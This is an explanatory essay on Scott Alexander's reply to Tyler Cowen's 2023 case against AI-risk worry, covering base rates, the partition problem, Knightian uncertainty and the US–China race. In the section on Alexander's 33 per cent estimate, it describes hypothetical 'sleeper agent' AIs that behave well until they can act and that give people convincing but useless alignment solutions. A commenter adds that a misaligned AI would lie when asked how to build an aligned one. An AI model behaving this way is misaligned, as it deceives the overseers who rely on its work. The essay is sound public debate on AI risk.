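# Scott Alexander's Replies to Tyler Cowen and Other AI Risk Skeptics

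## Tyler Cowen's case against worrying about AI, March 2023

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog on reasoning, science, medicine, politics and AI. In March 2023 and spring 2024, he answered people who see little reason to worry about advanced AI. His first reply was to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that America should press ahead with it. Alexander called this a fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, and Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution (2023) that Alexander had misrepresented him. The 2024 post addressed the argument that the alarm about AI is probably false because people have raised false alarms about new things before.

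The "MR" in Alexander's title stands for Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University, have written daily since August 2003. Cowen also founded Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for ambitious projects. Alexander writes in *What is Astral Codex Ten?* that his own blog grew out of "the rationalist community", a mostly online subculture whose members use probability theory, cognitive science and AI to tell truth from falsehood. Their main meeting place is the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, founded it in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, and Alexander soon became a regular contributor.

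### The moment

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said the model scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

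The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was one of them. Cowen does not mention the letter in his essay, which appeared on 27 March.

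Cowen thinks AI will change nearly everything and doubts only that anyone can predict how. This sets him apart from more typical sceptics such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender, who said in comments that Kahn collected that the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already happening.

### Some vocabulary

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Those who worry about it are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Cowen (2023) defined AGI more loosely when The Free Press reprinted the essay some weeks later, as AI so good that nobody can tell it from human intelligence.

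A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate. Life insurers, for example, use tables of death rates. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, applies the same method to extinction and starts from zero, since humanity has never died out. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. A forty-year-old smoker who climbs mountains could be compared with other forty-year-olds, with smokers or with climbers. Each of these comparison groups is called a reference class, and each gives a different base rate.

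Base rates can also become outdated. The economist Bryan Caplan had never lost a public bet when he wagered that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 had earned an A on one of them. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounted at the time in *AI #5*, an instalment of his weekly newsletter, Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him.

When there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability, economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk. A casino owner faces risk, because he knows the odds on a roulette wheel. A general in 1910 faced uncertainty about how aeroplanes would change warfare, and he would have had little basis for any probability he wrote down. Cowen does not use the term in his essay, but the idea is present throughout.

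### What nobody can foresee

Cowen begins *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) by arguing that nearly all of his American readers have lived in a bubble "outside of history", because their country's dominance has kept them fairly safe and they have seen no truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is about to bring such change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. He expects panic and great reversals of fortune, but he still expects AI to do considerably more good than harm.

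Noah Smith (2023), an economics blogger, called the post very good but disputed its premise the next day, arguing that people had been living with radical technological change for over a decade. Mowshowitz made the same objection in a long reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, citing the shift from rotary telephones to the internet and the upheaval of March 2020. The objection does little to weaken Cowen's argument, because he needs only the claim that AI will be a sharper break than anything in living memory, which Mowshowitz accepts.

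Cowen then argues from history that nobody at the start of the printing press had any real idea of what it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen is willing to count the Wars of Religion among its harms. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose the press. He accepts that people can forecast the short term, imperfectly, but says nobody can forecast further ahead, including Yudkowsky, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the next-door neighbour.

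Cowen concludes from these cases that contemporaries could not see what was coming and that the results were, on balance, good, but he does not quite separate the two lessons. Being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to expect a good one rather than a terrible one, so the essay's optimism has to rest on the record of good results.

Mowshowitz disputes that no one could have predicted the effects of fire. He suggests that an observer of the first humans to master it might have guessed that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. That forecast lacks detail, but it would have been right. He adds that the Greeks told a similar story, in which the gods forbid humans to have fire because they fear being displaced.

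The strength of this objection depends on what Cowen means by a "specific scenario". He concludes that people should respond to predictions of existential risk with radical agnosticism, because nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects and so "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". Thousands of different stories would make it true that people lose control of the future to machines, so that claim is much less specific than a story in which a particular system escapes from a particular laboratory. Mowshowitz thinks that most futures containing AI far more capable than people are bad by his values, however they come about. Cowen treats existential risk as one distant possibility among many, and never explains how he divides up the others.

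Cowen offers a theory of why clever people argue themselves into alarm. He argues that destruction is easier than creation, and also easier to describe ("boom!"). Explaining how a transformed society would hold together is much harder, and it gets no easier with practice. A person who starts from a blank slate and reasons at length will therefore drift towards pessimism, whatever the truth may be. Cowen especially mocks nine-part arguments that rest on concepts from eleven-year-old LessWrong posts. He could have added that an argument requiring nine independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, has only about a 39 per cent chance of holding.

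Mowshowitz answers that he hardly ever meets anyone who argues from how easy destruction is, and that his own worry needs few steps. He expects that something smarter and faster than people, and able to copy itself, will exist, that somebody will give it a goal, and that control of the future will help with almost any ambitious goal. Each step can be disputed, but this is not a nine-part argument. Cowen's opening also suggests a bias in the opposite direction. If most people cannot truly imagine living through an upheaval, as he says, they will probably underrate bad upheavals as well as good ones.

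At some point, Cowen continues, a reader's "inner Hayekian" has to take over. The reference is to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek (1945), in *Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. It lies scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, so no central planner can collect it and compute the best plan. Prices pass enough of it from person to person that people can coordinate anyway. Carried over to AI, the thought is that societies often arrive at an order which nobody designed and nobody could have described beforehand. A person's failure to picture how the world would hold together after AGI is then poor evidence that it would fall apart. (Cowen adds "Popperian?" in brackets, presumably because the philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can predict the course of history when it depends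 on discoveries still to come.)

This is Cowen's most serious support for his agnosticism, and Mowshowitz has some sympathy with it. Mowshowitz writes that he would worry far less if the future still rested on what humans wanted and decided, "in good Hayekian style", but he doubts that it will. The order Hayek described arises as people adjust to one another in pursuit of their own ends, and it serves people because they are the ones adjusting. The two sides disagree about whether it would still serve people once more capable machines did most of the adjusting, and Hayek's 1945 essay on prices and planners cannot settle that question.

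### Why go ahead anyway

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. In his view, American dominance and technological calm are both ending, probably soon, and people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI. So instead of asking whether to go ahead, he asks, "do we at least get something for our trouble?" He thinks that with AI we do, because intelligence becomes cheap and plentiful, and may help against other existential risks.

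Mowshowitz agrees that stasis is over. He had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew of nobody who did. But in the plane analogy, he would refuse to board, and if told that everyone must board some plane eventually, he would work on aircraft safety. Even if stasis is over, how fast to move and what to do first are still open questions. The signers of the pause letter asked for six months without larger models, not for stasis. They said that AI development in general could continue, and cited human cloning as a technology that society had already paused.

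Cowen argues against any waiting on geopolitical grounds. The United States leads in AI, he says, and the technology could extend its dominance a little longer. If Americans wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, given that governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz replies that this attitude would make the AI race faster and less safe, and that a shortage of good ideas for coordination does not prove that coordination is hopeless.

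Cowen ends the essay with an appeal to character, asking what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence. He argues that a society without the confidence to face it might perish with or without AI. "So we should take the plunge", he concludes, and he thinks Americans already have, since they built or at least tolerated a decentralized society that makes such plunges possible. Mowshowitz replies that the kind of civilization that turns away is one that wants to survive.

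Cowen still supports constructive work on alignment, as he would support improving any technology, and he has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures. (The AI fund that the programme opened in April 2022 was instead meant to find talented AI researchers in emerging economies, according to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*.) But he doesn't think AI development should stop just because alignment deserves work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also replied to Cowen, wanted much more than Cowen offered but less than a shutdown. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he compared the debate to the Covid dispute between permanent lockdown and doing nothing, and called for a crash programme on alignment modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American drive to develop vaccines.

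### Knowledge and choice

Cowen's claims about what people can know and his claims about what they should do support different conclusions. If only the claims about knowledge are true, then the long run is unforeseeable and lengthy argument breeds gloom. That would be a reason to distrust confident predictions of both doom and abundance, including Cowen's own expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. It would not settle whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

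Suppose that only the practical claims are true: change is coming regardless, and if America waits, China will get there first. These claims could justify going ahead even at a terrible risk. Mowshowitz gives an example, with numbers he does not endorse, in which everyone dies with 50 per cent probability if America builds AGI quickly and with 75 per cent probability if China builds it. If those are the only two options, America should build quickly, but "with heavy hearts". A race argument of this sort compares two dangers without showing that either is small.

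Adding a third option, a pause for safety work, also changes the comparison. Suppose a pause would cut the American figure from 50 to 40 per cent but bring some probability *q* that China finishes first. The risk after a pause is then 0.40 × (1 − *q*) + 0.75 × *q*, which stays below 0.50 as long as *q* is less than about 29 per cent. These numbers are made up, but any real decision would need estimates of the same quantities. Cowen's practical case depends on how likely a pause is to lose the lead and how much it would reduce the risk. He estimates neither, and writes only that he does not see the case for waiting.

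Both estimates would be forecasts, which puts the two parts of the essay in tension. If nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, Cowen has little basis for saying that the world would fare worse with Chinese AI than with American AI. He could reply that he allows for short-term prediction, and that this includes the next few years of rivalry between the two governments. That reply would cover predictions about who builds the strongest systems first, but not about what those systems go on to do.

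## Alexander's reply: the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander replied within days on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of going straight from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine," and named this inference the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He added that readers who can't make sense of the inference haven't missed a step, since it doesn't make sense and he calls it a fallacy for that reason.

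Alexander had seen the same inference for years from people who said that nobody knew when AGI would arrive and concluded that it must be far off. But AI had moved faster than most people expected since 2017, and he thought GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". He writes that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon". His judgment of GPT-4 was a little early. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, which GPT-4 falls well short of, and gives AGI even odds of arriving by 2034.

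His general point has held up better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

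Over a single year, forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best AI score was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 points too low. Cowen had allowed for some success in the short term, and these scores don't bear on whether AI will be safe. But anyone who took "nobody knows when" to mean a long wait would have been badly misled.

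One commenter on Astral Codex Ten read the sceptics more charitably. In this reading, they think the talk of a bomb is groundless speculation that nobody can act on until there is some evidence, not that it is safe to sit on a bomb with an unknown fuse. Another commenter replied that a person who had received a plausible threat would at least look under the seat.

### A low base rate

Alexander would normally steelman an opponent's argument, restating it in its strongest form before answering it. This time he had trouble working out what that form was, so he tried three guesses.

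One argument against worrying about AI is that almost nothing ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so anyone who says that AI might needs strong evidence, and nobody can have strong evidence about something so uncertain. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but it would be odd to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. There is no base rate for such an event, because nothing like it has happened before, and he thinks the same is true of AI more intelligent than people.

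A sceptic could look for a base rate instead. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a base rate of about zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which one species gave rise to a more intelligent one, such as *Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He says the new species wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a base rate of about 100 per cent. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis" and insist that it is best avoided.

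A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how wide the gap is. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and every possible value of its underlying chance seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For example, no extinctions in 100 inventions gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent, while 12 replacements in 12 successions gives 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Someone who gave the two classes equal weight would estimate 47 per cent. To get below 10 per cent, they would have to give the successor species less than about a tenth of the weight, and they would need a reason to do so. Alexander complains that Cowen offers no argument for preferring one base rate to another.

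Neither count deserves much trust. A species can count its own extinctions only if it has survived, so it will always find none, however dangerous its inventions were. The other count is also weak because australopithecines didn't deliberately create *Homo habilis*, and fossils seldom show whether one species killed off another or evolved into it.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that dismissing base rates as "reference class tennis" means ignoring experience and trusting clever arguments, like those that convinced people the world would end on 22 October 1844. But Alexander does use base rates where he can. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't. He can use a base rate there because everyone agrees on what to compare the drug with.

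Another commenter disputed the idea behind the species count, that greater intelligence brings dominance. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but couldn't easily control or destroy all the mice around them, and the same is true of mice with lizards and lizards with spiders. The commenter argued that only humans dominate other animals this way because human intelligence is different in kind. AI that was merely better at human-style thinking would then be roughly as dangerous as the most powerful humans, and the commenter saw no evidence that any further kind of intelligence is possible.

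This disposes of any simple law that the cleverer species wins. It does less to remove the worry about AI, because the one really large gap in the record did end in dominance, and chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. AI might not need a new kind of intelligence either. Another reader imagined millions of the world's most capable people living thousands of times faster than everyone else, and bent on controlling as many resources as they could. Each of them would think like a human, and they would still be terrifying rivals. (Mice also turned up on the hopeful side of the argument. They do very well out of human rubbish, a reader pointed out, and people bother to exterminate only the ones that get indoors.)

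### Counting scenarios

Alexander next guesses that Cowen is reasoning from his remark that every possible future is distant, and that extinction is only one of them. By that reasoning, if there are a hundred possible futures, extinction would have a 1 per cent chance.

Alexander returns to the starship example. The aliens may want to share their technology, study humanity, convert it to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. They may thrive at 800 degrees Fahrenheit and be on their way to Venus, or they may be long dead. They kill everyone in only one of dozens of such possibilities, so a person who simply counted possibilities would stop worrying.

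As Astral Codex Ten points out, this works only if all the entries are equally specific and equally likely. Suppose the list has 99 harmless outcomes and one lethal one, so the lethal one gets a probability of 1 in 100. The harmless outcomes could be split further, since the missionaries may belong to one alien church or another, and the uranium buyers may pay in gold or in technology. Once there are 199 harmless outcomes, the lethal one's probability falls to 1 in 200, though nobody has learned anything about the aliens. If we instead keep the 99 harmless outcomes and split the lethal one into 100 methods of killing everyone, the chance of death rises to 100 in 199, or about even.

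This is the partition problem. Giving every possibility equal probability produces an answer only after someone has decided how to divide up the possibilities, and a person who knows nothing has no grounds for preferring one division to another. Cowen never counts futures this way, but he puts extinction "on a par" with the other distant possibilities and gives no other reason for ranking it there.

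### No proof, therefore zero

Alexander also considers a cruder argument, that people should give a zero chance to anything nobody has proved. He compares it to how doctors reasoned in the early days of the coronavirus. They looked for studies of whether the new virus could spread between people, found none, and announced that there was no evidence it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, but they assumed by default that it couldn't and opposed quarantine. The virus then spread between people "just fine". Alexander says that when nobody can prove a claim either way, people have to make their best guess at its probability, which is rarely zero.

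One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked why Alexander bothered to refute something that Cowen was obviously not saying. The question is fair, since calling a risk a distant possibility doesn't put it at zero. But some of Alexander's readers did put the risk at zero. One of them explained that "0" is easier to say than "so low that it is 0 for all practical purposes", and that any adult should understand this.

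How small a chance has to be before it makes no practical difference depends on what is at stake. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to eight million. Most people would call both chances tiny, but a government would spend far more to remove the second. But another commenter warned that anyone who takes every minute probability seriously becomes a constant victim of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening some enormous harm that is almost certainly made up. That is a good reason to ignore some tiny risks, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is one of them, and it doesn't apply to people who think the chance is one in three.

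Alexander's defenders accused sceptics of playing "null hypothesis football". They argued that a sceptic who says "not convinced" is assuming the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, when he could as easily assume that AI is dangerous until somebody proves it safe. The charge is fair against anyone who gives no reason for the default. But making danger the default creates a problem, because people can invent endless dangers, and each would be presumed real until somebody disproved it.

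The commenter who had brought up the chimpanzees made this point with the Vogons, the aliens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who demolish the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. A Vogon fleet might be on its way, and rapid progress in AI might be the only hope of stopping it. There is no evidence for or against this. Another reader suggested that geothermal power might disturb the temperature differences that drive plate tectonics and cause a geological catastrophe. He then said he had made this up to sound plausible, and asked whether people found themselves worrying about it anyway.

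Somebody promptly answered that the Earth's mantle holds vastly more energy than humanity uses in a year, so geothermal power stations will not cool it noticeably. It may be easy to make up a danger, but a simple calculation was enough to dismiss this one, and nobody has dismissed the danger from AI that way. The real disagreement is about whether AI is more like the Vogons or the starship. Astronomers in Alexander's story have seen the starship, whereas the Vogon commenter thought that predictions of superintelligent AI had no good science behind them. That view was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Something very capable is clearly approaching, though its success in mathematics is little evidence of whether it will be friendly.

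### Putting a number on it

Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent. He wanted Cowen to give a figure too, and asked whether "distant possibility" meant 33 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. He suspected that Cowen liked the phrase because it let him reassure most readers while acknowledging some risk to anyone who might accuse him of arrogance.

The 33 per cent comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which Alexander posted two weeks before Cowen's essay. He admits that he goes back and forth more than he can justify. His case for optimism is that many generations of AI will come between today's systems and one able to kill everyone. Some of these should be as clever as the greatest human scientists and at least roughly cooperative, so people could set millions of them to work on alignment. They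 would have all the computing power and data people could give them, while a hostile AI would have to build its weapons in secret. He expects the helpful systems to solve alignment before a hostile AI can build those weapons.

The pessimistic case is the same, except that some of the helpers are "sleeper agents". A clever enough AI with the wrong goals would behave perfectly until it had a chance to act on them. If people asked it to solve alignment, it would give them a convincing solution that didn't work.

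Alexander's figure of 33 per cent was in the middle of a wide range of estimates. He lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2 per cent, the median machine-learning researcher in one survey at 5 to 10, the average person working on alignment at about 30, and Yudkowsky apparently above 90. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten thought such numbers were worthless. One complained that the post discussed probability at length without any mathematics. Another suspected that Alexander had chosen 33 per cent for social reasons, because it was low enough that he wouldn't look like a crackpot and high enough to keep his standing among people who fear AI. A defender replied that the post was meant to rebut Cowen's case for a figure near zero, and did not depend on 33 per cent being right. That is correct, but it also means that rebutting Cowen does not support Alexander's number.

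By June 2026 Alexander had lowered his estimate to a 20 per cent chance that AI will want to eliminate humanity by the time people can no longer stop it. He would say 50 per cent if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives pushed them. He finds today's language models surprisingly friendly and still hopes AI will solve alignment before it becomes unstoppable. He thinks a very good alignment team, with years to work and plenty of computing power, would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre and hurried one.

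The 20 per cent covers only the chance that AI eliminates humanity. If it doesn't, Alexander sees a 30 per cent chance that it will permanently curtail human potential in some other way, for example by serving a regime with abhorrent values. Existential risk includes such outcomes as well as extinction, so the figure to compare with other people's estimates of it is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30), or 44 per cent.

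He admits that the 20 per cent is rough. He sees a 40 per cent chance that America and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time, but he doesn't lower his estimate to 12 per cent to account for it, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, and partly because pauses are likelier in worlds that were safer to begin with. He also admits that he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low". The suspicious commenter had said something close to this about the 33 per cent three years earlier.

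### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander bases his demand for a number on the rule that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Anyone who gives a different figure needs a specific reason beyond uncertainty. By this rule, if Cowen thinks extinction is unlikely, he needs to make a specific argument for that view.

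But the rule has the same partition problem as the list of alien intentions. Suppose every bloxor is exactly one of three things: greeblic, flimmic or dorpic. Someone who applied the rule to each possibility separately would give each a 50 per cent chance, for a total of 150 per cent. Likewise, the chances that AI will kill everyone, make everyone immortal or change very little can't all be 50 per cent.

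Readers of Astral Codex Ten quickly found a weakness in the claim that total uncertainty means a 50 per cent chance. One said he was totally uncertain whether aliens have green skin, but would still put the chance well below 50 per cent. Another answered that this isn't total uncertainty, since everyone knows that living things come in many colours. The first reader then asked whether "kresliks worgle", and refused to give that 50 per cent either, because worgling could be something most things do, like existing, or something most things don't, like playing.

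The reply about colours saves the rule, but only by limiting it to statements about which people know nothing, perhaps not even what the words mean. Nobody is that ignorant about AI, and Alexander doesn't apply the rule to it. If he did, his estimate would be 50 per cent. He is right that ignorance alone can't justify a low probability, but it can't justify a middling one either.

Some readers concluded that it is better to give no probability when uncertainty is Knightian. That may be more honest, but people still have to decide what to do. Another reader imagined standing on the bridge of an alien warship that can destroy the Earth, in front of a big red button that probably does something other than destroy the Earth. You can decline to estimate the odds, but you still have to decide whether to press the button, and most people would give up a lot to find out more first.

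### A society built to obstruct

Alexander ends with a joke about Cowen's claim that Americans built, or at least tolerated, a society able to take the plunge. He calls this nonsense on Astral Codex Ten, writing that Americans designed their society "for excellence at strangling innovation". He says they finally have a problem that only obstructionists, overactive regulators and people who hate everything new can solve. He compares this to the kind of film in which the basketball star Shaquille O'Neal stumbles into a situation where only basketball can save the world. He says it would be "a travesty" to deny America this chance to fulfil its purpose.

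Three commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected to the joke. One thought it so far from America's record of innovation that he trusted Alexander less for making it. Another argued that regulators seldom stop innovation and mostly push it from one field into another, often in ways they didn't intend. A third pointed out that the problem "is of course not solved if someone else gets it". American regulators can obstruct only American laboratories, and Cowen had already asked what would happen if China developed advanced AI first.

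## Cowen's answer and the dispute over what he had argued

Cowen answered on 30 March 2023, three days after his essay, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called himself a big fan of Alexander's but described Alexander's reply as "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He said Alexander had ignored the critical point, that AI "is all happening anyway", and should talk more to people in Washington. He also criticised Alexander for not engaging with historical reasoning, Hayek, Knightian uncertainty or the "all-critical" argument about China. Cowen added that nobody can do more to make AI safe until more of the progress is visible, and that long rationalist treatments of the subject are biased towards gloom.

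He posted much the same text as a comment under Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, and Alexander replied to it point by point.

### What Alexander left out

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes Cowen at length but leaves out the paragraph in which Cowen recommends radical agnosticism and supports work on alignment. He then skips five paragraphs that contain nearly all of Cowen's practical case: the end of stasis, the benefits of cheap intelligence, the American lead over China and the poor prospects for international cooperation.

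Alexander leaves out Cowen's practical case, which changes the apparent reason for Cowen's conclusion. In Cowen's essay, "So we should take the plunge" follows from the claim that upheaval is coming regardless and America may as well get some benefit from it. In Alexander's version, the sentence comes straight after the remark that all possibilities are distant. A reader who saw only the quotations would think Cowen wanted to go ahead because nobody knows what will happen. He didn't argue that, so his complaint is fair on this point. He also never wrote that everything would be fine, and he expected many bad disruptions.

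Alexander mostly hurt his own case by leaving out the paragraph on agnosticism, which contains Cowen's most direct inference from ignorance to low probability, the claim that all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely". Cowen makes the same inference less openly in the passage about distant possibilities, which Alexander did quote. The missing paragraphs don't remove this inference. They add a separate reason for going ahead, but no further reason to think the danger is small. Alexander therefore correctly described how Cowen played down the risk, but not why Cowen was willing to take it.

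Readers on Astral Codex Ten were divided. One gave Alexander "a 0/10 steelman score" for not discussing whether anyone could do anything about the danger, a question Cowen had emphasised. Another asked why Alexander couldn't attack one bad argument without going through the rest of the essay line by line. Alexander was free to do that, but he should have told readers that Cowen had other arguments for going ahead with AI.

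Cowen's list of neglected arguments is also a little unfair. He never says in the essay that safety has to wait for progress, and he never mentions Knightian uncertainty by name. He mentions China in only one sentence, as Alexander pointed out.

### Whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it

Alexander's main reply was that how hard AI would be to stop and how dangerous it is are separate questions. He asked whether people should give up on preventing global warming because global warming is happening. He argued that if Cowen really thought something was going to destroy the world, he should try very hard to prevent it, however difficult that looked. Alexander said he respected people who found existential risk very concerning but didn't know what to do because of the race with China. He was annoyed that Cowen gave reasons why AI would be hard to stop and then acted "like you've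 proven that the risk is low".

Mowshowitz developed the comparison, arguing that American security officials may care more about beating China than about the climate, and that China may go on burning coal. He considered this a real problem but no reason to let the planet overheat. Every country gained in the short term by polluting, and everyone despaired of an agreement, yet people still made considerable progress, partly because clean energy turned out to be fairly cheap.

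The comparison is stronger as a logical point than as a reason for hope. When one country burns less coal, the world warms a little less, whatever other countries do. But if a single laboratory can build an AI that kills everyone, restraint by all the others may only delay that outcome. Cheap solar power also gave polluters a selfish reason to change. Mowshowitz says it would be "amazingly great" if safe AI proved competitive in the same way, but nobody can count on that.

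Alexander also found Cowen's reasoning circular. Cowen expects history to restart mainly because of AI, so he can't use the restart as a reason to go ahead with AI. But the reasoning isn't circular if nobody can prevent AI, and on Marginal Revolution Cowen explained why he thinks nobody can. Language models were already popular, cheap to run and useful to businesses and armies. Several institutions had them, and ordinary people didn't find them repulsive the way they do cloning. American regulators might obstruct them but weren't going to ban them. Cowen concluded that it was too late to stop the technology and that people should "live with it."

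These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would withdraw GPT-4, but weaker reasons to reject the pause letter, whose signers had asked laboratories only to stop training more powerful models. Mowshowitz thought at most three groups could train one within six months: Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI with Microsoft.

Alexander agreed that China was the strongest argument for pressing ahead, but he thought the CHIPS Act had "seriously crippled" Chinese AI. (A reader noted that he presumably meant the American embargo on chip technology, since the act itself supports domestic chip-making.) Alexander wanted America to build the capacity to slow down in case China fell far enough behind. Cowen doubted that the act would change China's medium-term course and thought it might even speed China up.

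Alexander later described China as less crippled than that. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that America has about ten times China's computing power and that China is following fast and concentrating on applications. His argument no longer depends on China dropping out of the race, because he estimates that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model.

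Events in November 2026 mostly support Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A leading laboratory can therefore choose to slow down during a race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

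Cowen's claim that international cooperation was not an option now looks too strong. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the rivalry that worried Cowen continues much as before.

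### Acting without probabilities

Alexander told Cowen that his own post was entirely about how to handle Knightian uncertainty, and asked for a more specific argument. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten answered that anyone who gives an event a probability is denying that it involves Knightian uncertainty. If so, neither Alexander's 33 per cent nor Cowen's "pretty unlikely" is consistent with treating the question as one of Knightian uncertainty.

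People can still choose without probabilities. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each option by its best and worst cases, weighted by how pessimistic the chooser is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is between 1 and 50 per cent if America goes ahead and between 5 and 30 per cent if it pauses. Safety work during the pause lowers the upper figure, but a careless rival may take the lead, which raises the lower one.

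A complete pessimist looks only at the worst cases, 50 for going ahead and 30 for pausing, and so chooses to pause. A complete optimist goes ahead because the best cases are 1 for going ahead and 5 for pausing. Someone who gives the worst case a weight of *w* is indifferent when 50*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 30*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which makes *w* one-sixth. With these numbers, anyone who gives the worst case more weight than that should pause. With different ranges, the same person might go ahead, so Knightian uncertainty doesn't favour either choice by itself.

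One reason to lean towards caution is that people can build a delayed technology later but can't undo extinction. Cowen's point about learning is a reason against a long pause, which may teach researchers little if they can make AI safe only by studying more capable systems. A commenter who agreed with him cited MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, which had worked on alignment in secret with the tools it had and found no "magic bullet". The commenter wanted everyone to work in the open with the newest models. Another reader objected that a misaligned AGI would lie if asked how to build an aligned one.

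Alexander can't dismiss Cowen's point entirely, because his own optimism depends on future AI systems helping to solve alignment, which somebody has to build first. But he can dispute the timing. Researchers may need better models than GPT-4 to make progress on safety, but they don't necessarily need each new model as soon as a company can train it.

### Long arguments and short ones

Alexander thought the real disagreement was about what kind of argument deserves trust. He said that for each sentence in Cowen's essay, his own blog had a thousand-word treatment, and there was a book-length one somewhere on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. He couldn't see why readers should reject those and accept Cowen's "single-sentence quips". He asked Cowen for a "very boring" post that explained each position and the reasons for it.

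Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that it was fine to make a point "in a single observation". He may be right that long arguments about AI tend towards pessimism. But a short argument can mislead too, because it leaves out the assumptions a critic would want to check.

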